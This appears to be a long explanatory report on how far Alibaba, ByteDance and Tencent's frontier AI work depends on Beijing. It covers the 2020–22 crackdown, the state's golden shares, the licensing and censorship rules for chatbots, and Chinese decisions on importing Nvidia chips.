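# How independent Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent's frontier AI work is from Beijing

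## What independence means here, and what the 2020–22 crackdown changed

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are Chinese internet companies that build some of the country's strongest artificial intelligence models. They belong to private investors and compete hard with one another. But the Chinese government can fine them, withhold licences and give them orders, so foreign governments and customers have to judge how far the companies' AI work is their own. "Beijing" is the usual shorthand for the central authorities of the state and the Communist Party, whose agencies sometimes want different things.

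Jack Ma and 17 partners founded Alibaba in Hangzhou in 1999 as an online marketplace, and a partnership of senior managers still nominates most of its board. Its models are called Qwen. Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, was founded in 1998. Its co-founder Ma Huateng, known as Pony Ma, still runs the company, although the Dutch-listed investment company Prosus owns a much larger stake than he does. Tencent's models were long called Hunyuan. The newest, Hy4, came out in November 2026, according to the company's results announcement, 腾讯's *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三個月及九個月業績公布* (2026). Zhang Yiming founded ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, in Beijing in 2012. He owns about a fifth of it, and global investors own most of the rest. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, had 172 million monthly users in December 2025, according to Caixin's *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways*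 (2025).

The companies pay for most of their AI work themselves. Alibaba's capital spending, much of it on data centres and chips, was 67.8 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2026 and 50.5 billion (about $7.5 billion) in the September quarter (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). In August it also sold HK$80 billion of new shares to fund AI. Tencent's capital spending in the September quarter was 81.4 billion yuan, more than six times the figure a year earlier (智东西, 2026, *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一*).

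ByteDance is unlisted, so its numbers come from leaks. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, put its planned spending for the year above 200 billion yuan ($30 billion). 丁 (2026), in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*, reports that by September the company was considering spending as much as $70 billion and had nearly closed a $29.6 billion loan coordinated by Citigroup and JPMorgan. It can afford to borrow, as its profit fell by only a single-digit percentage, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. Local governments may well help all three companies with cheap land, power or tax breaks, but most of the money comes from profits, shareholders and banks.

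A company that funds itself can still depend on the state in at least four ways. Deterrence is influence that comes from a company's expectation of punishment, without an order. Formal control means rights written into shareholdings, board seats, licences or regulations, such as the 1% "golden shares" that state bodies hold in some subsidiaries. Direction is a specific instruction or permission about what a company may buy, build, release or sell, such as which chips it may import. Affiliation is a tie to the military or to state bodies that serve it, which under US law can put a company on the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies.

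Proof of one kind of state influence is only weak evidence of the others. An official can sit on the board of a firm's subsidiary and never mention AI, and a firm with no state shareholder can still get a phone call from officials that it can't ignore.

### Why the share register settles so little

*Beyond Ownership* (Milhaupt and Zheng, 2015) argues that ownership reveals little about how independent a large Chinese firm is from the state. It presents evidence that the state has less control over state-owned firms, and more control over private ones, than its ownership stakes suggest.

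State-owned companies often ignore government orders. In March 2010 the agency that supervises the largest of them ordered 78 companies to get out of real estate, which was not their main business. Almost three years later fewer than a quarter had done so, and many had expanded their property arms. But private companies sometimes obey instructions that have no clear basis in law. In 2010 the state planning agency called in the main cooking-oil producers three times to talk them out of raising prices. At one of these "interviews" it told them to freeze prices for four months, and they did.

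Milhaupt and Zheng also found that 95 of the founders or controllers of China's 100 largest private firms held, or had held, posts in party-state bodies such as people's congresses. The same was true at eight of the ten largest internet firms. Most of these posts carry little power, but they offer access to banks, regulators and protection, and a firm without them runs a risk. The owner of Rizhao Steel, a private steelmaker, held political posts only in a neighbouring province, and he fought a takeover by a state-owned rival and lost. Milhaupt and Zheng use "capture" to describe the general pattern, in which firms gain advantages by aligning with the leadership's priorities, regardless of who owns their shares.

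They add that this doesn't give the government "unbridled control" over private firms, and their evidence predates both the 2020 crackdown and modern chatbots. Still, it suggests that knowing a Chinese company is private should change one's estimate of its autonomy only a little. One also has to look at what happens when company and state want different things, as in the best-documented conflict of this kind, which began with a speech.

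### From Ma's speech to the end of "rectification"

On the night of 23 October 2020, Ant Group, Alibaba's payments and lending affiliate, which Jack Ma controlled, priced its shares for what he called the largest listing in human history. The next day, Ma spoke at a finance conference in Shanghai. In a translation by the newsletter Interconnected, he compared the Basel Accords, the international rules on bank capital, to "a seniors club", accused China's banks of a "pawnshop mentality" and complained of regulators who would run an airport like a railway station.

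Nine days later, four financial regulators, including the central bank, summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives, China Daily reported. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange stopped the listing. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) gave as the official grounds the summons itself and a change in the regulatory environment, which meant Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing or disclosure. The sale would have raised $34.5 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, according to Caixin's *Ant Group’s $34.5 billion IPO in Shanghai and Hong Kong suspended* (2020).

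The change in the rules was real. Ant found borrowers, scored them and passed most of the lending to banks; its prospectus showed that other institutions funded or had bought about 98% of the credit. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 46/2020* (2020), from the Bank of Finland's research institute, reported that regulators had just published draft rules that would cap the size of online loans, limit lenders' own borrowing and make platforms fund a much larger share of each loan. Such rules would have made Ant look less like a technology company and more like a bank, with a bank's valuation. Two days after the halt, the Shanghai Stock Exchange made much the same point in its *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2021), referring to Ant's "business structure and profit model".

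Malay Mail (2020) carried a Wall Street Journal report, citing unnamed officials, that Xi Jinping had personally decided to stop Ant's IPO. Early in 2021, according to Euromoney's *Spinning Ant's IPO*, the Journal gave another reason: investigators had found that well-connected investors behind layers of funds stood to profit. One early investor was Boyu Capital, where a grandson of former president Jiang Zemin was a partner. If that account is right, the kind of connection that Milhaupt and Zheng describe as protection had become a liability.

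The State Administration for Market Regulation, China's competition authority, raided Alibaba next, on 24 December 2020, and on 10 April 2021 fined it 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market position. The fine was 4% of Alibaba's domestic sales in 2019 and, as Caixin (2021) noted, three times the previous record, a penalty on the American chipmaker Qualcomm. Alibaba said it accepted the fine "with sincerity". Within three days of the fine, according to a chronology by the law firm Slaughter and May, financial regulators had told Ant to correct its payments business. The competition authority had also called in 34 internet companies, including Tencent, given them a month to correct their practices and asked them for public pledges.

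Tencent's troubles were more scattered. In July 2021 the competition authority blocked a merger of two game-streaming sites that Tencent backed and ordered its music arm to give up exclusive deals with record labels. In August another regulator limited under-18s to three hours of online gaming a week. Officials approved no new games between July 2021 and April 2022, and Tencent, the world's largest games company, did not get a commercial game approved until November 2022.

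ByteDance escaped a large fine, but it had already experienced regulators' power first-hand. In April 2018, media regulators shut its popular joke app and Zhang published an abject apology. In 2021, it shelved plans for a foreign listing after officials told it to deal with data-security risks, the Wall Street Journal reported. That year, a national ban on for-profit tutoring in school subjects also destroyed much of its education business.

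The crackdown ended slowly. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, where his voting rights fell from more than half to about 6%. That July the central bank and other regulators fined Ant 7.1 billion yuan (just under $1 billion) and Tencent's payments arm about 3 billion yuan. Ant had still not listed when the competition authority announced on 30 August 2024 that Alibaba had completed three years of "rectification".

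### Does the fear reach AI?

According to the argument that the crackdown still governs AI decisions, the companies learned from it that the state could impose very large losses. On this view, they now anticipate Beijing's wishes when they decide what AI to build, buy and release, so Beijing rarely has to ask.

Alibaba could afford its fine, which was a little over a third of what it now puts into capital spending in a single quarter. The larger losses were a listing halted in an afternoon, a founder's control of his company, and a fall of about four-fifths in the share price between October 2020 and October 2022. Covid lockdowns, rising American interest rates and new competitors explain part of that fall, but everyone running a Chinese internet company would have noticed the crackdown's part in it.

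Exactly what they learned is less clear. Ma disappeared from public view for about three months after the halt and seldom spoke in public afterwards. Fortune (2024) treated his December 2024 speech to Ant's staff, about the opportunity in AI, as a rare event. This fits a narrow lesson, which is not to insult regulators publicly days before needing their approval for a listing. The argument requires founders to have learned a much broader lesson, which is to guess what officials want and do it unasked. A founder can learn the narrow lesson without his engineers changing anything about a model.

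Extending the argument to AI is its weakest step, and events since 2025 provide evidence both for and against it. On 17 February 2025 Xi met a group of private entrepreneurs. Jack Ma attended, and Pony Ma sat beside Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI start-up DeepSeek (Liu and Guan 2025, *Alibaba, Tencent’s Expansion Into AI Creates Opportunities*). One week later Alibaba announced it would invest more than 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud computing over three years, more than it had spent on all capital projects in the previous decade.

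DeepSeek had just astonished the industry with a cheap and powerful model, which gave every competitor a reason to spend, and a company is unlikely to draw up a plan of that size in seven days. The plan was therefore probably not repayment for the company's rehabilitation. Tencent made its big decision of the month, to put DeepSeek's models into its own chatbot, four days before the meeting. The meeting probably did reduce the fear of another crackdown, but it also reminded everyone that Beijing decides whether there will be one.

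The private-economy law, which the legislature passed on 30 April 2025, likewise provides for equal market access and restricts arbitrary fines and seizures, while obliging private businesses to support the Party's leadership. No Chinese court could use the law to overrule that leadership, so it should protect a company better from a greedy local government than from Beijing. The easing of the campaign since 2023 is similarly insecure. *China still wants to control Big Tech. It's just pulling different strings* quotes a Hong Kong investor who called the easing "a concession to economic reality" and thought the aim of control had survived.

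Regulators have meanwhile remained active. In May 2025 the competition authority and other agencies summoned the food-delivery platforms, including Alibaba's, over their price war. In September the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, disciplined ByteDance's news app and Alibaba's browser company over content in their trending lists. Neither case concerned AI models. The delivery case suggests that these companies don't always change course when officials first intervene. In July, less than two months after the summons, Alibaba announced 50 billion yuan of new subsidies for the same business, and regulators promptly summoned the platforms again.

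### Overdue regulation, or a lesson in obedience

Much of the campaign would have made sense even without political motives. According to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Group Fined USD2.78 Billion for Abusing Dominant Market Position*, the competition authority concluded after four months that Alibaba had been barring merchants from rival platforms since 2015. Merchants who opened a second shop on a competitor's site could find that Alibaba had cut traffic to their first (Oxford Law Blogs, 2021), and EU regulators would have objected to that too. A lender that keeps the fees while banks bear nearly all the credit risk is also a familiar worry after 2008. Even in the week after the IPO was halted, Chandler and McGregor (2020), in *Jack Ma's stalled IPO is about more than Beijing saving face*, disputed the view that Ma's manners explained everything.

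Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, gives the fullest version of this reading in her book *High Wire* (2024). She argues that Chinese agencies left the platforms alone for years, partly because the leadership wanted growth. When the leadership signalled a change, the agencies all moved at once, each with its own powers and reasons to look zealous, and they went too far. The leadership eased off once the damage to the economy became plain. Zhang attributes the severity more to how the system passes signals downward than to any plan to break the companies.

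This reading explains the content of the penalties better than the story of a vindictive leader does. It explains the timing of the Ant halt less well, since regulators had known Ant's business model for years and had let the share sale reach its final week. Nor does it rule out deterrence, because deserved punishments frighten people too. But it does change what companies should fear. If the offence was monopoly and risky lending, a careful company can obey the rules and otherwise build what it likes. Obeying the rules would not be enough if the offence was displeasing the leadership, and companies would then be most careful with AI, which the leadership cares about a great deal. In Zhang's own account, which falls between the two, the rules were real, but when and how hard officials enforced them depended on politics.

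What the companies do in AI can't by itself show how independent they are, because most of what Beijing wants from them is also good business. They invest heavily in AI, as Beijing wants, but so do Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, none of which is afraid of the CAC. 丁 puts those four companies' capital spending for 2026 at $725 billion. In August 2026, Semafor described the Chinese companies as chasing profits from business customers while a price war threatened their margins, which is how rivals behave anywhere. The lack of recent punishments over AI doesn't settle the question either, because one would see the same thing whether the companies were free or so cautious that nobody needed to punish them.

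A case would be good evidence of how independent a company is if Beijing's preference were known but not binding, following it would cost the company real money, and the company had a practical alternative. Two cases come close, though neither is about AI. ByteDance gave way when it shelved its listing, but Alibaba did not give way over its delivery subsidies. It can also be some evidence of Beijing's influence if a company changes course after an official signal when the market hasn't changed, but internal documents or testimony from former executives would be much stronger.

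Purchases of Chinese chips are the most promising test within AI, and they show how hard it is to get clean evidence. ByteDance has been spending a larger share of its budget on domestic chips, and Feng gives two motives: reducing geopolitical risk and heeding Beijing's call. Washington can cut off American chips at any time, so even a company with no fear of Beijing would want a second supplier. In May 2026, Beijing had also not yet allowed companies to import Nvidia's H200, which Washington had already cleared for sale to China. Because the main alternative was closed, ByteDance's choice of domestic chips is weak evidence of what it would have done out of fear alone.

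## State golden shares and the rules for chatbots

Golden shares, officially called "special management shares", are the best-known formal control over the three companies. The nickname comes from the European privatisations of the 1980s, when governments often kept one share that let them block a takeover. Laura He of CNN traces the Chinese version to 2013, when the leadership wanted to open state-backed media firms to private investors without losing control of them. As people began getting their news on phones, officials extended the idea to companies the state had never owned.

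In the spring of 2016 officials circulated a draft plan for 1% stakes in internet companies. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in May that the government would grant news licences in exchange for the shares and a board seat, and that its representatives could block content but would stay out of other day-to-day decisions. Global Voices, citing Caixin, described a more ambitious plan for video sites, with stakes of up to 10% and a say over investments and senior appointments. The media regulator advised state investors that year to demand at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times investigation that the NZ Herald republished in January 2023. Fox Business' *Beijing Pushes for a Direct Hand in China's Big Tech Firms* reports that some companies expected the idea to come to nothing, partly because their shareholders might sue.

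A majority owner can usually appoint most of the board and collect most of the profit, but the holder of a 1% golden share can do neither. Any power the holder has must come from special terms in the company's charter or from who the holder is.

A party committee, unlike a golden share, involves no ownership. It is an organisation of Communist Party members among a firm's own staff, and foreign companies in China have such committees too. Its influence depends largely on what other jobs its leaders hold. Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), by a company that sells data on Chinese firms, identifies Zhang Fuping as both ByteDance's party secretary and its editor-in-chief, the executive in charge of censorship. The state's director in the part-owned ByteDance subsidiary also has a formal say over who becomes editor-in-chief.

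### Three stakes, one known set of rights

| | ByteDance | Alibaba | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary | Beijing ByteDance Technology (now Beijing Douyin Information Service) | Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology | Shenzhen Yayue Technology |
| Date of the 1% stake | April 2021 | 4 January 2023 | 18 October 2023 |
| Buyer | WangTouZhongWen, owned by three state bodies including a CAC-backed fund | Wangtou Suicheng, under the CAC's investment fund | Wangtou Zhicheng, under the same fund |
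| Price | 2 million yuan | Unknown | 600,000 yuan |
| New director | Wu Shugang | Zhou Mo | Unknown |
| Special rights | Documented in the charter and bylaws | Only the purpose is known, from unnamed sources | Unknown |

Outsiders have seen only ByteDance's terms. The Financial Times obtained the subsidiary's documents, which give the state shareholder one of three board seats. Wu, who took the seat, had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary. ByteDance can't appoint or dismiss the editor-in-chief of its Chinese media platforms without his approval, and he may chair a "content safety committee" or choose its chair. He also votes on strategy, investment plans, mergers, profits and the subsidiary's top three executives, but the other two directors can outvote him on some of these matters.

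The price suggests that nobody saw the stake as a financial investment. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat* put the subsidiary's registered capital at 200 million yuan after the deal, so the state bought its 1% at face value. The subsidiary holds licences for Douyin, China's most popular short-video app.

Sayari, relying on press reports, says the stake was a response to the Trump administration's attempt to force a sale of TikTok's American business. The dates don't fit, because ByteDance had agreed to the stake in late 2019, according to Ye in *Beijing takes ‘golden share’ in a Tencent subsidiary, records show*, and Trump didn't order the sale until August 2020. Sayari also says the CAC ordered all online news services to adopt special management shares in 2017, but the regulation it cites covers only providers that meet certain conditions and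 leaves the details to later rules.

Much less is known about Alibaba. Two people involved told the Financial Times that the CAC wanted tighter control over content at Youku, a streaming site, and UCWeb, a browser company. Zhou Mo is also the name of a mid-level CAC official. The two are probably the same person, but neither Alibaba nor the CAC has confirmed it. The terms may well resemble ByteDance's, since the aim and the investor are similar, but this is a guess from a single example.

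The Tencent stake offers little evidence about rights but some about bargaining power. In January 2023, a person close to the company told the Financial Times that Tencent was pushing for a state body from Shenzhen, its home city, to take the shares instead of the Beijing-based fund. Nine months later, a subsidiary of that fund bought them, so Tencent apparently didn't get the state shareholder it wanted.

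### Who runs the models

The state's shares may have nothing to do with AI if they are in companies that stream video and publish news. The available records mostly support this for Alibaba. On 31 August 2023 its cloud division said it had filed Qwen, then called Tongyi Qianwen, for regulatory approval, according to China Daily. A legal notice from the software company JetBrains lists Alibaba Cloud Computing as the provider of Qwen-Max. Neither source links Qwen to Guangzhou Lujiao. The state's stake in that company could still affect some products that use Qwen, because Alibaba's AI search app, Quark, grew out of the browser business.

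ByteDance's case is less clear. According to the Doubao Team's *Privacy Policy* (2024), the team behind its models consists of Beijing Chuntian Zhiyun Technology and its affiliates. Cheng (2026), in *ByteDance-backed Volcano Engine says Doubao model hits 120t daily tokens*, names Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud platform, as the model's operator. Neither name is the part-owned subsidiary's. But "affiliates" is vague, and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) refers to "Douyin's Skylark". The CAC's register lists ByteDance's model as Skylark.

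"Douyin" there may be shorthand for ByteDance's business in China, or it may mean that Beijing Douyin Information Service, the company with Wu on its board, filed the model. In that case, the subsidiary would be legally responsible for the model's answers to the public, and Wu's powers over content could plausibly cover them. But those powers wouldn't obviously cover the researchers, who could work for another company in the group.

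Reports of the stake in Tencent's Shenzhen Yayue describe the company's business only as information technology and internet services. They don't mention a connection with Hunyuan, but the description is too vague to rule one out.

State ownership works differently at some of the start-ups. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), also from a seller of corporate data, traces the ownership of five Chinese model developers and deliberately leaves out Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. At DeepSeek, the state has bought into the company that builds the model. The report puts a national AI fund's stake there at 0.28%, but on the reported terms of a June 2026 funding round, that is the only outside stake with a vote. WireScreen calculates many of its percentages by following chains of shareholders, and it warns that ownership is not the same as control.

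### Does 1% mean a veto?

A golden share would let Beijing veto these companies' AI work only if several conditions were all met. People often say that the shares let Beijing veto what the companies do, and Sayari writes of control over "major investment decisions, and even outright veto power".

To influence frontier AI work through golden shares, the state would need a stake in the company that controls that work. It has bought into Chinese subsidiaries, not their parent companies. TikTok's *Myth vs. Fact*, a lobbying document from 2023, lists the five directors of ByteDance Ltd, the parent company, and says none belonged to a government or state body. A parent can move staff, money and computing equipment to another subsidiary where the state has no board seat.

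The stake would also need to come with a director. It did at ByteDance and almost certainly did at Alibaba, but it is unclear whether it did at Tencent. That director would need the power to block a decision alone. At ByteDance, Wu can veto the choice of editor-in-chief, but on at least some business questions he has one vote in three, so he can't block a decision alone. Practice elsewhere may differ, but Sayari's own footnotes cite a Reuters report that Kuaishou, a rival video company, denied its state shareholder had any veto over its business.

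Lastly, the veto would have to cover decisions about AI. An editor-in-chief can decide what a news app shows, but that is weak evidence of control over how many chips ByteDance buys or whether Alibaba releases a model's weights.

So the claim is wrong as a general statement, though a narrow version is true of censorship at ByteDance's Chinese media apps. Voting rules probably matter little, since few directors would want to outvote a CAC official when the CAC licenses their apps. But that pressure comes from the CAC's powers as a regulator, which it would have without owning any shares. The share mostly adds a regular place at board meetings, which gives the CAC early notice of the company's plans.

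ByteDance says the stake exists because Chinese law requires media licences for certain news and information products. TikTok says the stake has "no bearing on ByteDance's global operations outside of China", and ByteDance told the Financial Times that the subsidiary had no "ownership, visibility or input" into those operations. In 2022 ByteDance removed "ByteDance" from the subsidiary's name, which The Information reported was partly to reduce confusion with the offshore parent. The documents are consistent with this defence, but assurances about TikTok and other operations abroad don't cover Doubao, which is a Chinese product for Chinese users.

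### A licence for every public chatbot

Chatbots in China face stronger formal control, regardless of who owns them. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), issued with six other agencies, took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone offering AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities.

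The Measures borrow their "filing" procedure from older rules on recommendation algorithms, but it works quite differently for generative AI, as ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* points out. In practice it is a licence. Alibaba Cloud introduced Qwen in April 2023 but was still waiting to launch the chatbot to the public when it announced its filing at the end of August.

*What is China's AIGC Filing?*, which Sabio wrote for a firm that sells help with the process, explains that a company applies to the CAC's office in its province with details of the model, its training data and its safety tests. The company also supplies working accounts so that officials can try the product. The process can take several months. An app that calls another company's approved model needs only a lighter registration, but a company that retrains the model will probably have to complete the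 full filing. By 30 June 2026 the CAC had recorded 988 completed filings and 598 registrations, so it is not restricting the market to a few favoured firms.

A national standard sets out what the tests should cover. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Companies keep lists of forbidden keywords and two sets of test questions, one that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. The standard builds on a 2024 technical document that required a separate bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing the model's output. In samples from the other two sets, the model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

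The questions that a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and national heroes, so the 5% limit means a company can't pass with a model that refuses to discuss politics. The model has to give answers that officials will accept, which can be harder for a user to recognise as censorship than a refusal. However, CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

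The authorities do enforce some of the rules. Between April and July 2025 the CAC ran a campaign against "abuse of AI technology", and then reported that the start-up BaiChuan had dropped questionable data sources and the security company 360 had improved its blocking of political content. Since September 2025 companies must label AI-generated material, both visibly and in the file's metadata, and in April 2026 the authorities took action against ByteDance apps over such labels. Sabio lists possible penalties ranging from a summons to removal of an app. For a chatbot with Doubao's audience, even a short suspension would probably hurt more than a fine.

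### What the models won't answer

The most careful measurements are in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026). Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating the set in 100 separate conversations for each model. Many of the questions were about events and people that China's censors had already suppressed elsewhere.

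When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist.

To test whether training on a censored internet alone could explain these answers, Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English. The Chinese models refused less often in English, but the change was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap narrowed sharply on 30 less sensitive topics, so weak technology or a generally cautious design is unlikely to explain it. Pan and Xu say they haven't proved that regulation is the cause, but deliberate compliance seems the best explanation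 for much of the gap.

None of the four Chinese models tested belongs to Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent. The same rules bind those companies, so their public chatbots are likely to behave similarly, but these results don't show how often they would refuse. Refusal rates ranged from 32% to 60% even among the three models released after the Measures took effect, so companies seem to have a fair amount of freedom in how they comply.

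*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) includes Qwen. It compares refusals of political requests with refusals of equally severe harmful requests that aren't political, so a model that refuses too much of everything doesn't look politically censored. Alibaba's platform sometimes blocks a request to Qwen and returns an error code from its content inspection system. The study counts these blocks as refusals, so some of the refusals it records for Qwen come from the platform rather than the model.

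This is why the open-weight versions of Qwen, which anyone can download, may behave differently from the one Alibaba hosts. A user who runs Qwen on their own machine avoids Alibaba's platform filter but still gets whatever Alibaba trained into the weights, including any slanted answers. A downloaded Qwen should therefore refuse less often but still not be neutral. Users can also retrain it, as the American search company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025 to remove the censorship.

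A model's intended audience may matter too. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and scored how favourable each description was. Chinese models built mainly for users in China differed from those built for users abroad.

### Why censored output is weak evidence about research

The rules for chatbots don't show that Beijing controls the laboratory that built Qwen, even if it can decide what Qwen says about Tiananmen. Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so Alibaba's engineers can try a new architecture or train a larger model for internal use without filing anything under the Measures.

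The same licensing system covers foreign companies. Mercedes-Benz got a virtual assistant through it in 2025, and the CAC announced a filing for Apple Intelligence in July 2026. A licence to serve the Chinese public doesn't prove that Beijing controls a company's research, since by that reasoning it would also control research at Apple and Mercedes-Benz. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, which analyses the filings in bulk, finds a crowded market driven by private companies, with little sign of a central plan.

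Rules on a chatbot's output still affect research to some extent. Rules on training data affect a model long before any user sees it, as BaiChuan found, and a company is unlikely to build wholly separate models for research and for sale. Testing and filing also take up engineers' time. The CAC learns a good deal from a filing about the model's architecture, training and computing resources. Officials could use that knowledge to steer research, but the filing rules themselves don't specify what a company should research.

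## State decisions about chips, staff and the export of models

Direction is easier to recognise than deterrence, because an official tells a company what it may or may not do. Since 2025 Chinese officials have told Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent which Nvidia chips they could buy and where they could keep them. Officials have also restricted foreign travel by some senior AI staff, and in October 2026 they proposed controls on exporting certain AI technology. Only the export proposal and some general rules on leaving the country have been published. Most of the rest was reported by journalists citing unnamed people.

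| Decision | Who decided | What the companies wanted | What they got | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000D, September 2025 | CAC | To test and order the chip | An instruction to stop | Unnamed people |
| Nvidia H200, 2026 | State planning agency | Probably more than 400,000 in total | About 10,000 each for several companies | Mostly unnamed people |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 5500, September 2026 | Industry ministry | More than 3 million | A signal of approval | Unnamed people |
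| Travel by senior AI staff, from May 2026 | Unclear | Unknown | Limits on trips abroad | Unnamed people; general exit rules are public |
| Foreign access to top models, mid-2026 | Commerce ministry | Unknown | Meetings, but no rule | Unnamed people |
| Export of 23 AI technologies, October 2026 | Commerce and science ministries | Unknown | A draft with wide exemptions, and registration in the meantime | Published notice |

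### Chips the companies wanted and couldn't import

Washington has restricted sales of Nvidia's advanced chips to China since 2022, and in 2025 Beijing also became an obstacle to buying from Nvidia. That August, Reuters reported that officials had summoned Tencent, ByteDance and others to explain why they were buying the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China, but its sources did not describe a ban. In September, the Cyberspace Administration of China told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, according to the Financial Times. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of them.

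The H200 is a better test, because Washington had agreed to the sales. Chinese chips can't yet match it for training large models, though it isn't Nvidia's newest. In December 2025 Donald Trump let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the sales revenue, and by May 2026 the US had licensed about ten companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. But each purchase also needed approval from China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

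For months, almost no Nvidia H200 chips reached China. Nvidia's finance chief said in May that the H200 had not yet earned any revenue there. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that very few had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

By then Beijing had begun to relent. The Information reported in July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200s if they stated how many they needed and why. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) describes Chinese concerns that a flood of American processors could hold back China's own chip industry and that the chips might be a cybersecurity risk. According to Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026), applicants also had to explain why a Chinese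 chip wouldn't do. Feng's own source confirmed the plan for Alibaba.

The total might be less than 200,000. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) cites The Information's claim that this was under half of what the companies had requested, which would put their requests above 400,000. Officials also wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first for inference, which is running a finished model for users.

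The first chips entered the mainland in August. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000, although Washington had cleared each to buy up to 100,000. Regulators wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland and told them they could ship to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system, according to the Financial Times account in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Some later reports, such as *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* (2026), say that the companies had to keep their first shipments in Hong Kong. The Financial Times account is probably more accurate, because Reuters also later reported that chips had entered the mainland.

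By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Permission to store them there was of little use because, according to Tom's Hardware, the city doesn't have the power supply to run so many chips. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026) reports that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and that small quantities reached the mainland through intermediaries. One source said an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) on the mainland, three times the price a year earlier.

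Nvidia built the stockpiled chips for other Chinese customers too, so the stockpile doesn't measure the three companies' orders alone. Nearly all the figures come from unnamed people, but on-record statements from Nvidia and Kessler match them on how little got through. The price suggests buyers wanted far more chips than they could get.

Beijing has treated a less powerful Nvidia chip differently. In September 2026 the industry ministry asked companies how many RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards they wanted and how they would use them, and told some of them that it intended to approve the purchases. Reuters reported the next month that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million, worth over $35 billion at list price. The cards may not all be delivered, but the orders are a change from a year earlier, when the CAC told companies to stop ordering a similar card.

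### Why the 2027 budgets moved to Chinese chips

The three companies are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers. Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), attributes the move to American restrictions, although it looks like obedience to Beijing. In November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, most of them in Southeast Asia. Chinese developers had relied on renting those chips to train their best models.

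Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may move up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips, rentals and related hardware. Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent overseas. None of the three has settled on an amount, because they don't yet know how strictly Washington will enforce the rules. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the American rule "sets everyone back in China."

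Each company has its own plan for replacing Nvidia. Alibaba will spend more on T-Head, its in-house chip unit. ByteDance will put more into its own chips and keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon. Tencent may buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker it backs, though it expects Huawei to remain its largest Chinese supplier. All three may struggle to get enough chips, because Chinese factories can't keep up with demand and the new American rules restrict Chinese designers' use of foreign factories. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said the company may lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

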